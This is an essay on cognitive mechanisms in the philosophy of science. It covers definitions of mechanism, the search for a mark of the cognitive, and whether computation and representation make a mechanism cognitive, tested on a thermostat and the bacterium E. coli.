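# Cognitive mechanisms: how philosophy, psychology and artificial intelligence define and analyse them

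## What a mechanism is and how it explains

A cognitive mechanism is a set of organised parts whose activities produce a mental capacity, such as remembering a name, recognising a face or adding two numbers. Psychologists and neuroscientists often say they are searching for such mechanisms, and since the 1990s a group of philosophers of science, the "new mechanists", has tried to define exactly what a mechanism is. They took most of their early examples from biology, where the parts are easier to see. Researchers have since used the new mechanists' vocabulary in disputes about the mind and about what happens inside artificial neural networks.

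The word "mechanism" is much older than the new mechanist movement. In the seventeenth century, Descartes, Boyle and others held that all change in nature comes down to matter in motion and bodies pushing against one another. The new mechanists kept the interest in parts and causes but dropped most of the rest of this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) explains that a mechanism in their sense may involve chance, run in loops or have parts scattered over a wide area, and that it need not be a machine.

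### From laws to mechanisms

The covering-law model, developed by Carl Hempel and other logical empiricists, was the standard account of explanation for much of the twentieth century. On this model, to explain an event is to deduce it from a law together with facts about the starting conditions. But many such deductions explain nothing. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height and the angle of the sun, and the height does explain the shadow. One can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, one can deduce that a man who takes birth control pills will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. And anyone who explains a patient's sleep by the general truth that opium makes people sleep has only repeated what needed explaining. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, counts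 these difficulties among those that made mechanisms attractive.

Another objection comes from biology, where explanations seldom cite laws. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's 2005 paper *Explanation* describes how cells store the energy of food in a molecule called ATP. In the last phase of the process, cells make no more than three units of ATP for each unit of oxygen they consume. One could call this a law, but a biologist who knew only the ratio would still want to know why it holds. It holds because the ATP-forming step occurs three times along the chain of reactions that ends in water. Bechtel and Abrahamsen also searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that contained both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", but none that contained both "law" and "protein synthesis". A count of titles is weak evidence about what explanation is. The ATP case is stronger evidence, and psychology has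 many like it. Robert Cummins, whom they cite, pointed out that psychologists call their regularities "effects" and treat them as things to be explained. For example, the discovery of the Garcia effect, the avoidance of a food that once preceded nausea, did not explain how the avoidance comes about.

### Three definitions and a minimal one

In 1996, Stuart Glennan gave what was arguably the first definition. He wrote that a mechanism for some behaviour is a complex system that produces the behaviour through parts that interact "according to direct causal laws". Glennan therefore still relied on laws, but applied them to the interactions between parts within the mechanism. He also set a strong condition on the parts, that it should be possible, at least in principle, to take one out and study its properties elsewhere.

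Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, objected that such laws are rare in neurobiology and molecular biology. Ohm's law describes some of what happens when neurons signal, but no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. They also thought that talk of "interactions" leaves out what the parts do. They defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from starting conditions to finishing ones. By "regular" they meant that a mechanism works in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. Neither Glennan nor Bechtel and Abrahamsen included this requirement in their definitions.

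Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The heart, for example, pumps blood because its four chambers contract and relax, its four valves stop blood flowing backwards, and these movements are precisely timed. Bechtel and Abrahamsen were wary of including start and finish conditions because these encourage people to picture a mechanism as a linear sequence. A heart is part of a circulatory system and responds continuously to changes in it.

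Each of these extra requirements excludes something that scientists would want to call a mechanism. Requiring regularity excludes mechanisms that work only once or occasionally, and requiring a function excludes those that serve no purpose. In the greenhouse effect, for example, sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the warmed Earth emits infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb it, plausibly without any of this serving a purpose. Glennan and others therefore settled on a "minimal" definition, which most of the field has since adopted. It defines a mechanism for a phenomenon as a set of entities, or parts, whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. The terms are deliberately abstract, and a writer can interpret each of them strictly or loosely as the work requires.

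### The four elements

An example from Machamer and colleagues illustrates these terms. The voltage inside a resting nerve cell is roughly 70 millivolts lower than outside. When a signal spreads along the cell, this voltage rises and briefly becomes positive. The rise depends on sodium channels, proteins that span the cell's membrane. The approaching signal repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped part of the protein, and this part turns and opens a pore. Hairpin-shaped parts then move into the pore, where the pattern of their charges lets sodium through and keeps other ions out. Positively charged sodium flows in and raises the voltage further.

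The *phenomenon* here is the rise in voltage. Every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon, and the phenomenon determines which parts belong to it. A nerve cell also contains equipment for repairing its DNA, but that equipment isn't part of this mechanism because it contributes nothing to the rise in voltage. (Testing whether a part contributes is a hard problem in itself.) If we were explaining a different phenomenon, different parts of the same cell would belong to the mechanism.

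The *parts* are the channel, its corkscrew and hairpins, the membrane and the ions, with their shapes and charges. Few philosophers now insist on Glennan's condition that a part must survive removal, since some biochemical parts exist only briefly. A weaker requirement is that the components of a part should interact more strongly with each other than with neighbouring parts.

The *activities* are what the parts do, such as repelling, turning, opening or flowing in. A part together with its activity is a component. Philosophers disagree about what makes an activity a case of causing. Machamer and colleagues hold that there is nothing more general to causing than particular activities like these, and that science discovers which activities there are. Others, following James Woodward, hold that one thing causes another, roughly, if changing the first would change the second.

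Woodward's view rests on the idea of an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one variable, made to see what else changes as a result. Andersen explains in *A field guide to mechanisms* that an intervention is informative because it sets the variable independently of whatever normally determines it. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but if someone pushes the needle down by hand, the reading no longer depends on air pressure and no storm follows. The barometer therefore does not cause storms. Interventions can mislead, though, when the system adjusts. In up to 30 per cent of gene-deletion experiments, biologists observe no effect on the organism. Andersen, following Sandra Mitchell, attributes this to the genome's capacity to reorganise itself, with spare copies or quite different genes taking over the deleted gene's function. The absence of an effect is therefore poor evidence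 that the gene did nothing before the deletion.

That leaves *organisation*, which separates mechanisms from mere heaps. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference, which it takes from William Wimsatt, with a sandpile and a mantle clock. The mass of the pile is the sum of the masses of its grains:

M = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

Swapping two grains or raking the pile into another shape does not change its mass, M, and adding a grain increases M by exactly that grain's mass. Wimsatt calls such a property aggregative. A clock, by contrast, keeps time only if each wheel is in its own place and turns at its own rate, so having all the right wheels is not enough. Similarly, in the nerve cell, the channel must sit across the membrane, there must be more sodium outside than inside, and the pore must open before the sodium can flow.

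### Earlier causes and inner workings

In 1984, Wesley Salmon distinguished two kinds of explanation, which can both answer the question "Why did the balloon expand?" An etiological explanation cites earlier causes, such as the warming of the air around the balloon. A constitutive explanation describes the organised parts and activities that make up the phenomenon. In this case, the molecules inside the balloon move faster and strike its skin with greater force.

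We can ask the same two questions about memory. One is how children develop the ability to recall episodes from their own lives, and the answer will include the growth of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and conversations with parents. The other is how people encode an episode when it happens, which is a question about working parts. Most of the philosophical argument over cognitive mechanisms concerns this second, constitutive kind of explanation, which Salmon left undeveloped.

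The distinction also clears up an apparent conflict over laws, such as the gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mechanists deny only that this law gives a constitutive explanation, since it implies that heated balloons expand but doesn't describe what goes on inside them. Some critics have taken mechanists to deny that such a law can ever help to explain. However, one can still explain a particular expansion by citing the heat, just as one can explain a case of lung cancer by citing smoking, without describing the steps in between.

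### Mechanisms and models of them

A mechanism is distinct from any model of it, since the sodium channel worked long before anyone drew a diagram of it and scientists have carefully diagrammed mechanisms that do not exist. Bechtel and Abrahamsen infer that mechanisms do not explain anything by themselves. People do the explaining, using models such as diagrams, equations, verbal descriptions and computer simulations. Carl Craver, by contrast, has called the mechanisms in the world "objective explanations", and regards texts and diagrams as good in part because they represent these mechanisms correctly. The first view is called "epistemic" and the second "ontic", and the disagreement between them has lasted for years. Hochstein thinks it is mostly about words, because Craver also distinguishes the mechanism from the text that describes it and from the act of making an audience understand.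 That seems right, since both camps would reject the same bad models because nothing in the world corresponds to them.

A model of a mechanism can fail by being incomplete or by being false. Machamer and colleagues call an incomplete model a mechanism sketch. It contains at least one black box, where nobody can yet name the part or activity that belongs there. A how-possibly account describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon. If it also fits the available evidence, it is a how-plausibly account. A how-actually account describes the parts and activities that actually produce the phenomenon.

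Their history of protein synthesis has examples of each. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the order of the amino acids determines which protein results. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed where the cell gets the energy to build the chain and where in the cell this happens. The diagram was a sketch because it didn't show what puts the amino acids in order. The physicist George Gamow then proposed that amino acids drop into holes of different shapes along the DNA molecule. James Watson knew of evidence that proteins form in association with RNA, a related molecule, so in 1954 he proposed that the holes were in RNA instead. The ordering step now had a part and an activity, and the whole account made sense, but it was wrong. By 1958 biologists knew that DNA sequences differ greatly from species to species while the sequences of ribosomal RNA, which makes up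 most of the cell's RNA, are very similar. Holes in that RNA could hardly vary enough to produce so many different proteins. In the account that survived, one kind of RNA carries the order and another delivers the amino acids, and weak chemical bonds between the two match each amino acid to its place.

Zamecnik's sketch correctly described the energy and the site but did not explain the order. Watson's version did offer an explanation of the order, but it was wrong. Machamer and colleagues accept that an account can make a phenomenon intelligible without being true, which is why evidence about the actual parts matters even when an account is coherent. They also allow that completeness is relative, because researchers in each field stop at the parts and activities they find unproblematic. Molecular biologists, for example, rarely go down to quantum physics.

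### Whether everything is a mechanism

A definition that admits chance, loops, scattered parts, one-off events and systems without a function may admit everything. John Dupré, Lawrence Shapiro, Daniel Weiskopf and Woodward have all raised some version of this objection. Michael Silberstein's version, which Hochstein discusses at length, is a dilemma about the brain. Silberstein argues that much of what the brain does depends on features of whole networks, which one cannot identify by dividing the brain into localised parts and studying how they interact. Mechanists can either require localised parts, in which case many explanations in neuroscience are not mechanistic, or drop that requirement, in which case it is unclear how a mechanistic explanation differs from any other causal explanation.

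Mechanists usually limit the concept by listing things that are not mechanisms. The list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes objects that are not doing anything, correlations, and sequences in which one thing follows another without being caused by it, as Wednesday follows Tuesday. A jigsaw puzzle has parts in a definite arrangement but no causal organisation. The steps of a mathematical proof are connected logically rather than causally. The periodic table is a taxonomy that contains information about how countless mechanisms work but describes none of them. Fundamental laws are not mechanisms either, because nothing underlies them.

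The list shows that the word still excludes something, but it does not quite answer the charge that every causal *system* now qualifies. Most of the items have no causal structure, so a critic could make that charge and still agree that nearly all of them are excluded. The requirement of organisation is a better answer, because it rules out the sandpile's mass even though sand is physical. But some cases are unclear. Hochstein mentions the flow of a fluid, which results from interactions among molecules and yet stays the same if the molecules trade places. Whether that is a mechanism depends on how strictly one reads "organised", which the minimal definition does not specify.

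Hochstein argues that the dispute conflates several questions: what mechanisms in the world are like, how to represent them, and what makes an answer to a "why" question mechanistic. On this reading, Silberstein treats decomposition (dividing a system into parts) and localisation (assigning an operation to a part) as features that brains have or lack, when they are methods that investigators use. Hochstein also argues that mechanistic explanation would not become vacuous even if everything were a mechanism. Nearly everything is a dynamical system, in that it changes over time, yet dynamical explanation is not vacuous, because most sets of equations are wrong for any given system. Similarly, "opium causes sleep" and an account of how opium's chemistry acts on the body remain very different explanations, whichever definition of "mechanism" one adopts.

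The reply succeeds, but if Hochstein is right, calling a system a mechanism conveys almost nothing until a researcher names the particular phenomenon, parts, activities and organisation. The reply also leaves open Silberstein's factual question of whether the brain has parts stable enough to be worth naming.

### How scientists use the word

Working scientists use the word "mechanism" even more loosely. Ross and Bassett (2024), in *Causation in neuroscience*, found three uses among neuroscientists, who rarely say which they intend. In the narrow use, a mechanism consists of small-scale physical parts that push, bind or block, described in detail. Ion channels are the standard example. In the broad use, almost any causal system qualifies, including a network that spans the whole brain. The third use is non-causal. Some researchers call a mathematical property of a network a mechanism, and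 others apply the word to the neural correlates of consciousness without making clear whether they mean a cause of consciousness or only something that accompanies it.

Whether research counts as mechanistic can affect whether it is published or funded. The *Annals of Neurology* rarely publishes single-case reports unless they identify a new mechanism of disease or treatment. The US National Institute of Mental Health restricts several of its grant schemes to "mechanistic" clinical trials, which it officially defines to include any trial designed to understand "a biological or behavioral process". Reviewers and authors argue over whether papers contain mechanistic insight, and The Transmitter's *What are mechanisms?* reports that editors cannot give specific guidance about what would count. The article uses the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase-like" for the word "mechanism",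 meaning that it covers many ideas that still need to be distinguished.

Ross and Bassett ask researchers to state which meaning they intend. They would drop the non-causal use, and they see the most advantage in the narrow one because it is more specific than "cause". The philosophers' minimal definition is closer to the broad use, since it sets no limit on the size of the parts. A philosopher and a neuroscientist can therefore agree that memory has a mechanism while only the neuroscientist expects a description of molecules. Even within the philosophy of science, Andersen distinguishes five senses of the word and finds no substantive core that all five share. One of them applies to any single causal relation that an equation in a causal model represents.

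Psychologists who study number have run into the same confusion. Coolen, in *A Theoretical Position Statement on Mechanism Underlying Numerical Cognition*, published in July 2026, recalls giving talks on possible mechanisms behind mathematical skill, after which colleagues asked what the mechanisms were. Coolen proposes to keep the word for three kinds of research and to label each. "Macro-level" work offers a broad theory, such as Stanislas Dehaene's suggestion that arithmetic reuses brain circuits that evolved for other purposes. "Relational" work examines which further variables account for a known association. Gavin Price and Eric Wilkey, for example, tested why people's handling of quantities such as arrays of dots is associated with their handling of written numerals. They found that skill at mapping one onto the other and general abilities of mental control both helped to account for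 the link. "Micro-level" work investigates the process itself. Arnaud Viarouge and colleagues, for example, found that judging which of two sets has more items involves suppressing irrelevant features of magnitude other than number.

The labels would make papers easier to read, but they extend the word "mechanism" to findings that the minimal definition excludes. A pattern of association among test scores is a correlation, and Coolen concedes that relational studies do not identify the underlying process, though they help narrow down where to look for it. Only the micro-level example comes close to a mechanism in the philosophers' sense, and even there the researchers have identified an operation, suppression, without saying which part of the brain carries it out.

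## What makes a mechanism cognitive

The minimal definition of a mechanism covers the heart, the sodium channel and whatever in people lets them remember a name. Only the last is a cognitive mechanism, and the definition doesn't explain why. Smart (2022), in *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition*, gives the simplest answer by defining a cognitive mechanism as a mechanism responsible for a cognitive phenomenon. Smart needed this definition for a debate about whether human thinking can have working parts outside the skin and skull, but it applies equally well to the parts inside.

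The definition sets no condition on what the parts are or how they work. If remembering a name is a cognitive phenomenon, then whatever produces it is a cognitive mechanism, whether it consists of neurons, silicon or paper. A cognitive mechanism can therefore have parts that are not cognitive mechanisms themselves. Sodium channels help people to remember names, but a channel's parts produce a rise in voltage, which few people would call cognitive.

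Under the thin definition, we can't tell whether a mechanism is cognitive until we know which phenomena are cognitive. Smart calls this the problem of cognitive status and illustrates it with digestion. Robert Wilson, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa all appear to accept that digestion can take place partly outside an animal's body. But Wilson thinks that cognition can also extend beyond the body, while Adams and Aizawa are among the best-known critics of that idea. They could agree about where every part of a mechanism is and still disagree about whether the process is cognitive.

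### The search for a mark of the cognitive

A "mark of the cognitive" would be a set of conditions that all cognitive processes meet and no other processes do. Adams and Aizawa have argued since 2001 that science needs one. One condition they propose is that a cognitive process must involve underived content, meaning content that doesn't depend on anyone's conventions. They think a thought about a dog has such content, whereas the written word "dog" means dogs only because English speakers use it that way.

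The philosophers José Luis Bermúdez and Lawrence Shapiro hold that cognition must involve representations, which are internal states that stand for something. Aizawa has argued that a collection of special-purpose devices with nothing to unify them could not be a cognitive agent. Scientists sometimes just give a working definition. In *How we understand cognition*, for example, the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich uses "cognition" to mean the computational processing of information in systems capable of behaviour that goes beyond "mere reflexes".

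Work by the philosopher Mikio Akagi suggests three reasons for wanting a mark of the cognitive, a criterion for what counts as cognitive. One is to decide which systems cognitive scientists should study. In the 1960s researchers were mostly interested in abilities that few systems have, such as playing draughts and understanding language. Many now treat the control of movement by the senses as the central case of cognition, which makes plants and single-celled organisms candidates for study. A mark could also help researchers to choose between rival research programmes, and to decide which disciplines belong to cognitive science and should share its funding.

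These are jobs for a scientific concept, like "energy" in physics. But philosophers in this debate often support their conditions by appealing to intuition, and people's intuitions about cognition differ. Arras and Cerqui reported in 2005 that 44 per cent of people in Switzerland thought robots were genuinely intelligent and 56 per cent thought they were not. The everyday concept may also have no strict conditions to discover, because on the leading psychological theories of concepts, people sort things into everyday categories by overall similarity to typical or remembered examples.

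Turning from intuition to science doesn't solve the problem either, because cognitive scientists disagree about what they are studying. Some have identified cognition with the manipulation of symbols, and others with the spread of activity through networks, the changing state of a system that includes the body and its surroundings, or prediction. These definitions conflict, though each group has made progress by its own standards. Anyone who wanted to use a mark to choose between these programmes would first have to choose one of them to get the mark. This seems to me a strong reason to expect no agreed mark soon, though it doesn't show that one is impossible.

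Colin Allen has questioned whether cognitive science needs a precise definition of cognition, and researchers have certainly learned a great deal about memory without one. Smart replies that mechanists need at least some agreement about which phenomena are cognitive, because otherwise it will always be in doubt whether a given mechanism is cognitive. However, Smart adds that a general mark of the cognitive may be unnecessary. Even opponents of extended cognition accept that learning, memory, perception and reasoning are cognitive. If we could say what makes something a case of memory, we could classify its mechanism as cognitive without knowing what memory has in common with reasoning.

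This approach works well for people, since nobody doubts that they remember things, but less well for unfamiliar systems, where the dispute is usually about whether the system remembers, perceives or reasons at all. In those cases, one would want a condition on the mechanism itself.

### Operations on information

Bechtel (2008), in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Psychology*, distinguishes cognitive mechanisms from others by what their parts do. The operations in most mechanisms inside cells change material, for instance by moving ions or oxidising a substance, whereas those in most mechanisms that cognitive psychologists propose change information.

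Leite (2024) explains in *The Diversity of New Mechanism in Cognitive Science* that Bechtel uses "information" as a causal notion, on which an effect carries information about its cause whether or not anyone reads it. Certain cells in a frog's retina become active when an insect passes, so their activity carries information about insects. Nearly everything carries information in this sense, as a footprint does about a foot. But Bechtel adds that the operations in a cognitive mechanism make information available to guide behaviour.

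A biochemist who suspects that a substance is produced partway through a reaction can block the next step and see whether the substance builds up, or add some of it and see whether the later steps go ahead. For most of the history of cognitive psychology, researchers had no comparable method and relied on people's answers, errors and reaction times. Bechtel thinks that such measures can rule out a proposed account of the processing but reveal little about the nature of the operations.

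Psychologists have often divided memory into kinds instead of identifying the operations behind it. Endel Tulving and colleagues, for example, had people study a list of words and tested them after an hour and after seven days. People had to recognise the words in one test and complete fragments in the other, such as "_o_ma__c", which is much easier to complete after recently seeing "dogmatic". Over the week, recognition fell sharply, while success with the fragments barely changed. Tulving concluded that the two tasks depend on different memory systems.

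Henry Roediger and colleagues disagreed, partly because of brain imaging. When people completed the beginning of a word to make one they remembered studying, all the brain areas involved in ordinary word completion were active, and so were two others. Roediger and colleagues inferred that different memory tasks use different combinations of operations from a common pool. But neither they nor Tulving could say what the operations were.

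In *Mental Mechanisms*, Bechtel (2005) compared this situation with the early study of fermentation, the process by which yeast turns sugar into alcohol. Antoine Lavoisier described fermentation in terms of chemical elements, with part of the sugar gaining oxygen to become carbon dioxide and the rest losing oxygen to become alcohol. This was true, but chemists could not use it to work out which intermediate steps were possible. Around 1900, other researchers went to the opposite extreme by using the name of the whole process to describe one of its steps, asking whether a suspected intermediate called methylglyoxal would "ferment" as fast as sugar. Chemists made progress once they learned that organic molecules contain groups of atoms, such as phosphate and amino groups, and that the steps of fermentation add, remove or move these groups.

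Bechtel argues that cognitive scientists have looked for mental operations at levels both too high and too low. Those who build symbolic models look too high, because they describe what happens inside a person in terms of what whole people do. Alan Turing based his abstract computing machine of 1936 on human clerks who wrote numbers on paper and changed them according to rules, and later theorists put both the clerk and the paper inside the head. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had Simon and his children act out the steps of the Logic Theorist, an early program for proving theorems. Connectionists, who build networks of simple units loosely resembling neurons, look too low, because the operations that matter probably belong to larger parts. In vision, for example, one brain area extracts the edges of objects and another their motion.

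The analogy with chemistry is suggestive but not decisive by itself. Bechtel allows that mental operations might turn out to resemble the activities of whole people, though he thinks this would be very unusual in the history of science. He also finds it odd to suppose that parts for handling symbols evolved in animals that could not yet use symbols. This objection is reasonable against symbols that work much like sentences, but weaker against simpler internal codes. Bechtel's proposal specifies the type of operation to look for in a cognitive mechanism, but he acknowledges that we still lack a catalogue of such operations.

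### Computation

Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski hold, more specifically, that the mechanisms behind cognition compute. This requires an account of computing that doesn't already mention minds. *Should Physical Computation be Understood Mechanistically* takes a definition from Piccinini's 2015 book, on which a physical system computes when it manipulates a "medium-independent vehicle" according to a rule. A computer is a mechanism whose function is to do this.

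In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini describes a vehicle as a physical variable whose values can enter a system, be changed by it and leave again. In an electronic circuit, the vehicle might be a voltage that is either high or low. The rule relates what goes in to what comes out. For a NOT gate, one of the simplest components of a computer, the rule is that a high input voltage produces a low output voltage, and vice versa.

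"Medium-independent" means that the rule doesn't depend on what the vehicle is made of. The rule for a NOT gate requires only a variable with two distinguishable values and a device that swaps them, so one could build the gate from wooden levers, with "up" and "down" in place of high and low voltage. Digestion, by contrast, depends on the particular biochemical properties of enzymes and organs, as a British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS) review of *Physical Computation* points out. A set of levers might simulate digestion but could not carry it out.

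The last term is "function". A calculator is *for* calculating, so it malfunctions if a key sticks and it gives the wrong answer. A pebble rolling downhill can't malfunction, because it isn't for anything. Some readers are suspicious of purposes in nature. Piccinini answers that he defines functions by the causal powers things currently have, so that facts about purposes rest on facts that involve no purposes.

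Miłkowski also treats computation as something that physically organised mechanisms do. He insists that no purely computational explanation can be complete, because a complete one must also explain how the physical parts carry out the computation. On both accounts, then, the program is only part of the explanation.

Critics have concentrated on medium independence. Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, agrees that it would be useful to define computation without mentioning representation, but argues that Piccinini's attempt fails and notes that "medium-independent" can mean two things. Piccinini explains the idea in terms of degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways a variable can vary. Another objection is that chemists can also explain an explosion in terms of degrees of freedom, by describing how energy moves from chemical bonds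 into the motion of molecules. Piccinini's requirement that a computing mechanism have a function helps him answer this objection, because explosions generally have no function. Piccinini (2022), in *Neurocognitive Mechanisms Some Clarifications*, still insists on medium independence, but grants that some medium-dependent processes affect computation in the brain.

### Why Piccinini adds representation

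The definition so far covers computing mechanisms, many of which do nothing cognitive. Piccinini argues in *Physical Computation* that a system can compute without representing anything. A machine that reverses strings of digits, for example, follows a rule whether or not the digits stand for anything. He therefore adds representation to his account of cognition, and holds that neural computations over neural representations explain cognitive capacities.

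Piccinini argues that these computations and representations are real, mainly because cognitive neuroscientists use them to explain mental capacities successfully. If successful explanation is the measure of what is real, he writes in *Computation and Representation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, then they are real. He also holds that neuroscientists can observe and manipulate neural representations in the laboratory, so they are more than convenient assumptions. According to *Embodied (4EA) Cognitive Computational Neuroscience*, a state is a representation because it guides behaviour with respect to something in the environment.

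The argument from success is only as good as the claim that representation contributes to the success. A critic can accept all the findings about which neurons respond to what and how they affect behaviour, and still regard "representation" as just a label for those findings. The appeal to laboratory manipulation is more persuasive because it includes a prediction about what else we should be able to do if the label is correct.

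Piccinini and Bahar conclude in *Neural computation and the computational theory of cognition* that neural processes compute in a general sense but are neither digital nor analog, so computation in Piccinini's sense doesn't imply that the brain resembles a laptop. Piccinini and Bechtel share vocabulary, but two philosophers can mean different things by "neurocognitive mechanisms". Leite observes that Bechtel accepts information processing but is vague about whether the idea of mental computation is promising, while Piccinini makes computation central. Leite concludes that new mechanists are in no position to offer a single theory that unifies cognitive science.

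### Vehicle and content

Both distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle of a street map is paper and ink, and the content is the layout of the streets. In a computer the vehicles are physical states that stand for bits, and in a brain they are patterns of electrical activity. Bechtel holds that someone who wants to explain behaviour is interested in the content, not the vehicle.

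This creates a problem for mechanists. A mechanism produces a phenomenon through what its parts do, and it is hard to see what content could do. When one neuron excites another, the second responds to the chemicals that reach it, and it would respond in the same way if the first neuron's activity had stood for something else or for nothing at all. Only the vehicles appear to have effects. If so, content isn't a component of the mechanism, and it is unclear how it could help to make the mechanism cognitive.

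In reply, Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, grants that information is not a substance and plays no causal role, but argues that a system can still exploit the information that one of its states carries. I can use a map of Toronto to find my way or to soak up spilled milk. Both uses depend on the paper, but only the first depends on the match between the lines on the paper and the streets. If someone intervenes by redrawing a street on the map, I will get lost in a way that one can predict from the false content, but the map will absorb milk as well as before.

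Content can also unify an explanation. In an example that Yetman takes from Nicholas Shea, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by many routes. A purely physical account would have to differ for each route, because each uses different muscles and neurons. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is, we can explain all the routes in the same way and predict what the squirrel will do when we block its usual path.

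Aida Roige Mas (2022), in *Repositioning Cognitive Kinds*, instead proposes a way of classifying the working parts of mechanisms that allows representations to be among them. Whether that is necessary depends on what role content is meant to play. The replies drawn from Yetman show that content can explain something without being an additional cause. The phenomenon in these cases is a relation between an animal and things around it, such as finding the feeder, and the vehicles alone don't explain why their activity leads to the feeder rather than the garden shed. We also need to know how the vehicles relate to the garden. This seems enough to justify mentioning content in a mechanistic explanation, although the component is still the vehicle.

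Yetman turns these ideas into four conditions. An internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it. Yetman holds that the four conditions together are sufficient for representation but does not say whether each is necessary.

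The first condition has a mathematical definition. The mutual information between two variables X and Y is

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures how uncertain its value is on average, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows Y. Suppose a room is too cold half of the time, at random, so that the uncertainty about whether it is too cold is one bit. If a switch is closed whenever the room is too cold and open otherwise, knowing its position removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the switch is stuck shut, knowing its position doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the room carries as much information about the switch as the switch does about the room. Mutual information therefore can't be all there is to representation, and the other three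 conditions have to explain why the switch represents the room and not the reverse.

### Whether computation is in the mechanism or in the description

A more radical objection to definitions that appeal to computation is that physical systems compute only relative to someone's description of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. Its temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 stand for 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, which is what a NOT gate produces when its output feeds back into its input. If a system computes whenever its states can be matched with the steps of a computation, then the rock and almost everything else compute.

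Philosophers have therefore restricted the matching. Some require each physical state to cause the next, which rules out the rock because the sun heats it. Neal Anderson and Piccinini (2024) also require a physical state to be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the symbol it stands for. The rock fails this test too, because its temperature reveals whether the current 0 is the first or the second, and the symbol alone does not.

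Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that no such restriction is enough. They accept that mechanists have improved on older theories by requiring computational models to correspond to real parts and causes. But they argue that an accurate description doesn't make computation an intrinsic property of the mechanism, just as drawing a map accurately doesn't turn it into the territory. Somebody still has to choose where the system ends and which physical differences count as different states. They also argue that if two physically different systems carry out the same computation, it can't be identical with either system and must be an abstract type to which both belong. Taking the mechanism into account only narrows that type. Schweizer similarly concludes that computational descriptions are interpretations people adopt for practical purposes and that no independent fact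 makes them true.

The point about abstract types proves less than Bishop and Nasuto want. Human hearts and mechanical pumps also belong to a common type, which we can describe only by abstracting from flesh and steel, yet a heart would pump blood even if nobody had ever described one. The point about choices is more serious. A circuit engineer decides which voltages count as high, and the same circuit can carry out a different operation under a different decision. Anyone who defines a cognitive mechanism as a computing one needs to explain why one choice is correct for a brain, which has no engineer. Piccinini's account of function is meant to explain this, because the correct division into states would be the one that matters to what the system is for.

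Bishop and Nasuto are writing about consciousness, which they think depends on the metabolism of a living body. They agree that mechanists provide powerful tools for modelling cognition. One could therefore accept their conclusion about consciousness and still explain memory or arithmetic computationally.

### A thermostat

In a simple thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools until it closes a switch that turns on the heater. As the room warms, the strip bends back and opens the switch. On the thin definition, this is not a cognitive mechanism, because keeping a room warm isn't a cognitive phenomenon by ordinary standards. The Jülich definition probably excludes it as well, because the response is very similar to a reflex.

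It is less clear whether the thermostat meets the thicker definitions. The bend of the strip carries information about the temperature, and that information guides what the thermostat does, which is nearly all that Bechtel requires. The strip also comes close to meeting Yetman's four conditions. If someone warms it with a finger in a cold room, the heater stays off, as one would expect if the strip represented the temperature of the room. Yetman contrasts representation with reflexes and simple feedback loops, so the conditions are presumably meant to exclude the thermostat. The best way to exclude it is to deny that its behaviour is robust, because a lamp placed under the thermostat is enough to disrupt it. But robustness is a matter of degree, and the conditions don't specify how much is required.

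Piccinini's definition is more helpful, at least for the metal strip. The strip responds to heat and has to be made of a material that heat bends, so it is hard to see it as processing a medium-independent vehicle. A digital thermostat does contain a computing mechanism, although it keeps the room no warmer. If computation were all that mattered, we would have to say that replacing the strip with a digital thermostat made the heating system cognitive.

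### A bacterium

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so it drifts towards the food. It is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably, so it compares the current concentration with that of the last few seconds. Its receptors respond to the current concentration, while enzymes slowly add methyl groups (small chemical tags) to the receptors or remove them, so the number of tags reflects recent concentrations.

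We can't apply the thin definition until we decide whether this is memory. Smart's suggestion of starting from agreed cases doesn't help, because researchers disagree about this one. Those who see the control of movement as the core of cognition tend to count bacteria as cognitive, while Adams does not.

The bacterium is also a problem for Bechtel's contrast between changing material and changing information. Adding a methyl group is clearly a change in material, but it is also how the cell updates its record of the past. The contrast is better understood as one between two descriptions of an operation than between two kinds of mechanism, and Bechtel's distinction between vehicle and content already allows for this.

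Yetman's conditions fit the bacterium better than they fit the thermostat. Mutants that lack the enzyme for adding tags hardly ever tumble. Their receptors have few tags, as they normally would after a low concentration, so the cell keeps swimming as though the concentration were rising. Mutants that lack the enzyme for removing tags tumble almost constantly, as though the concentration were falling. Both changes are what one would predict if the tags represented recent concentration, so on this evidence they do. Whether that makes the bacterium cognitive depends on whether representation is enough for cognition.

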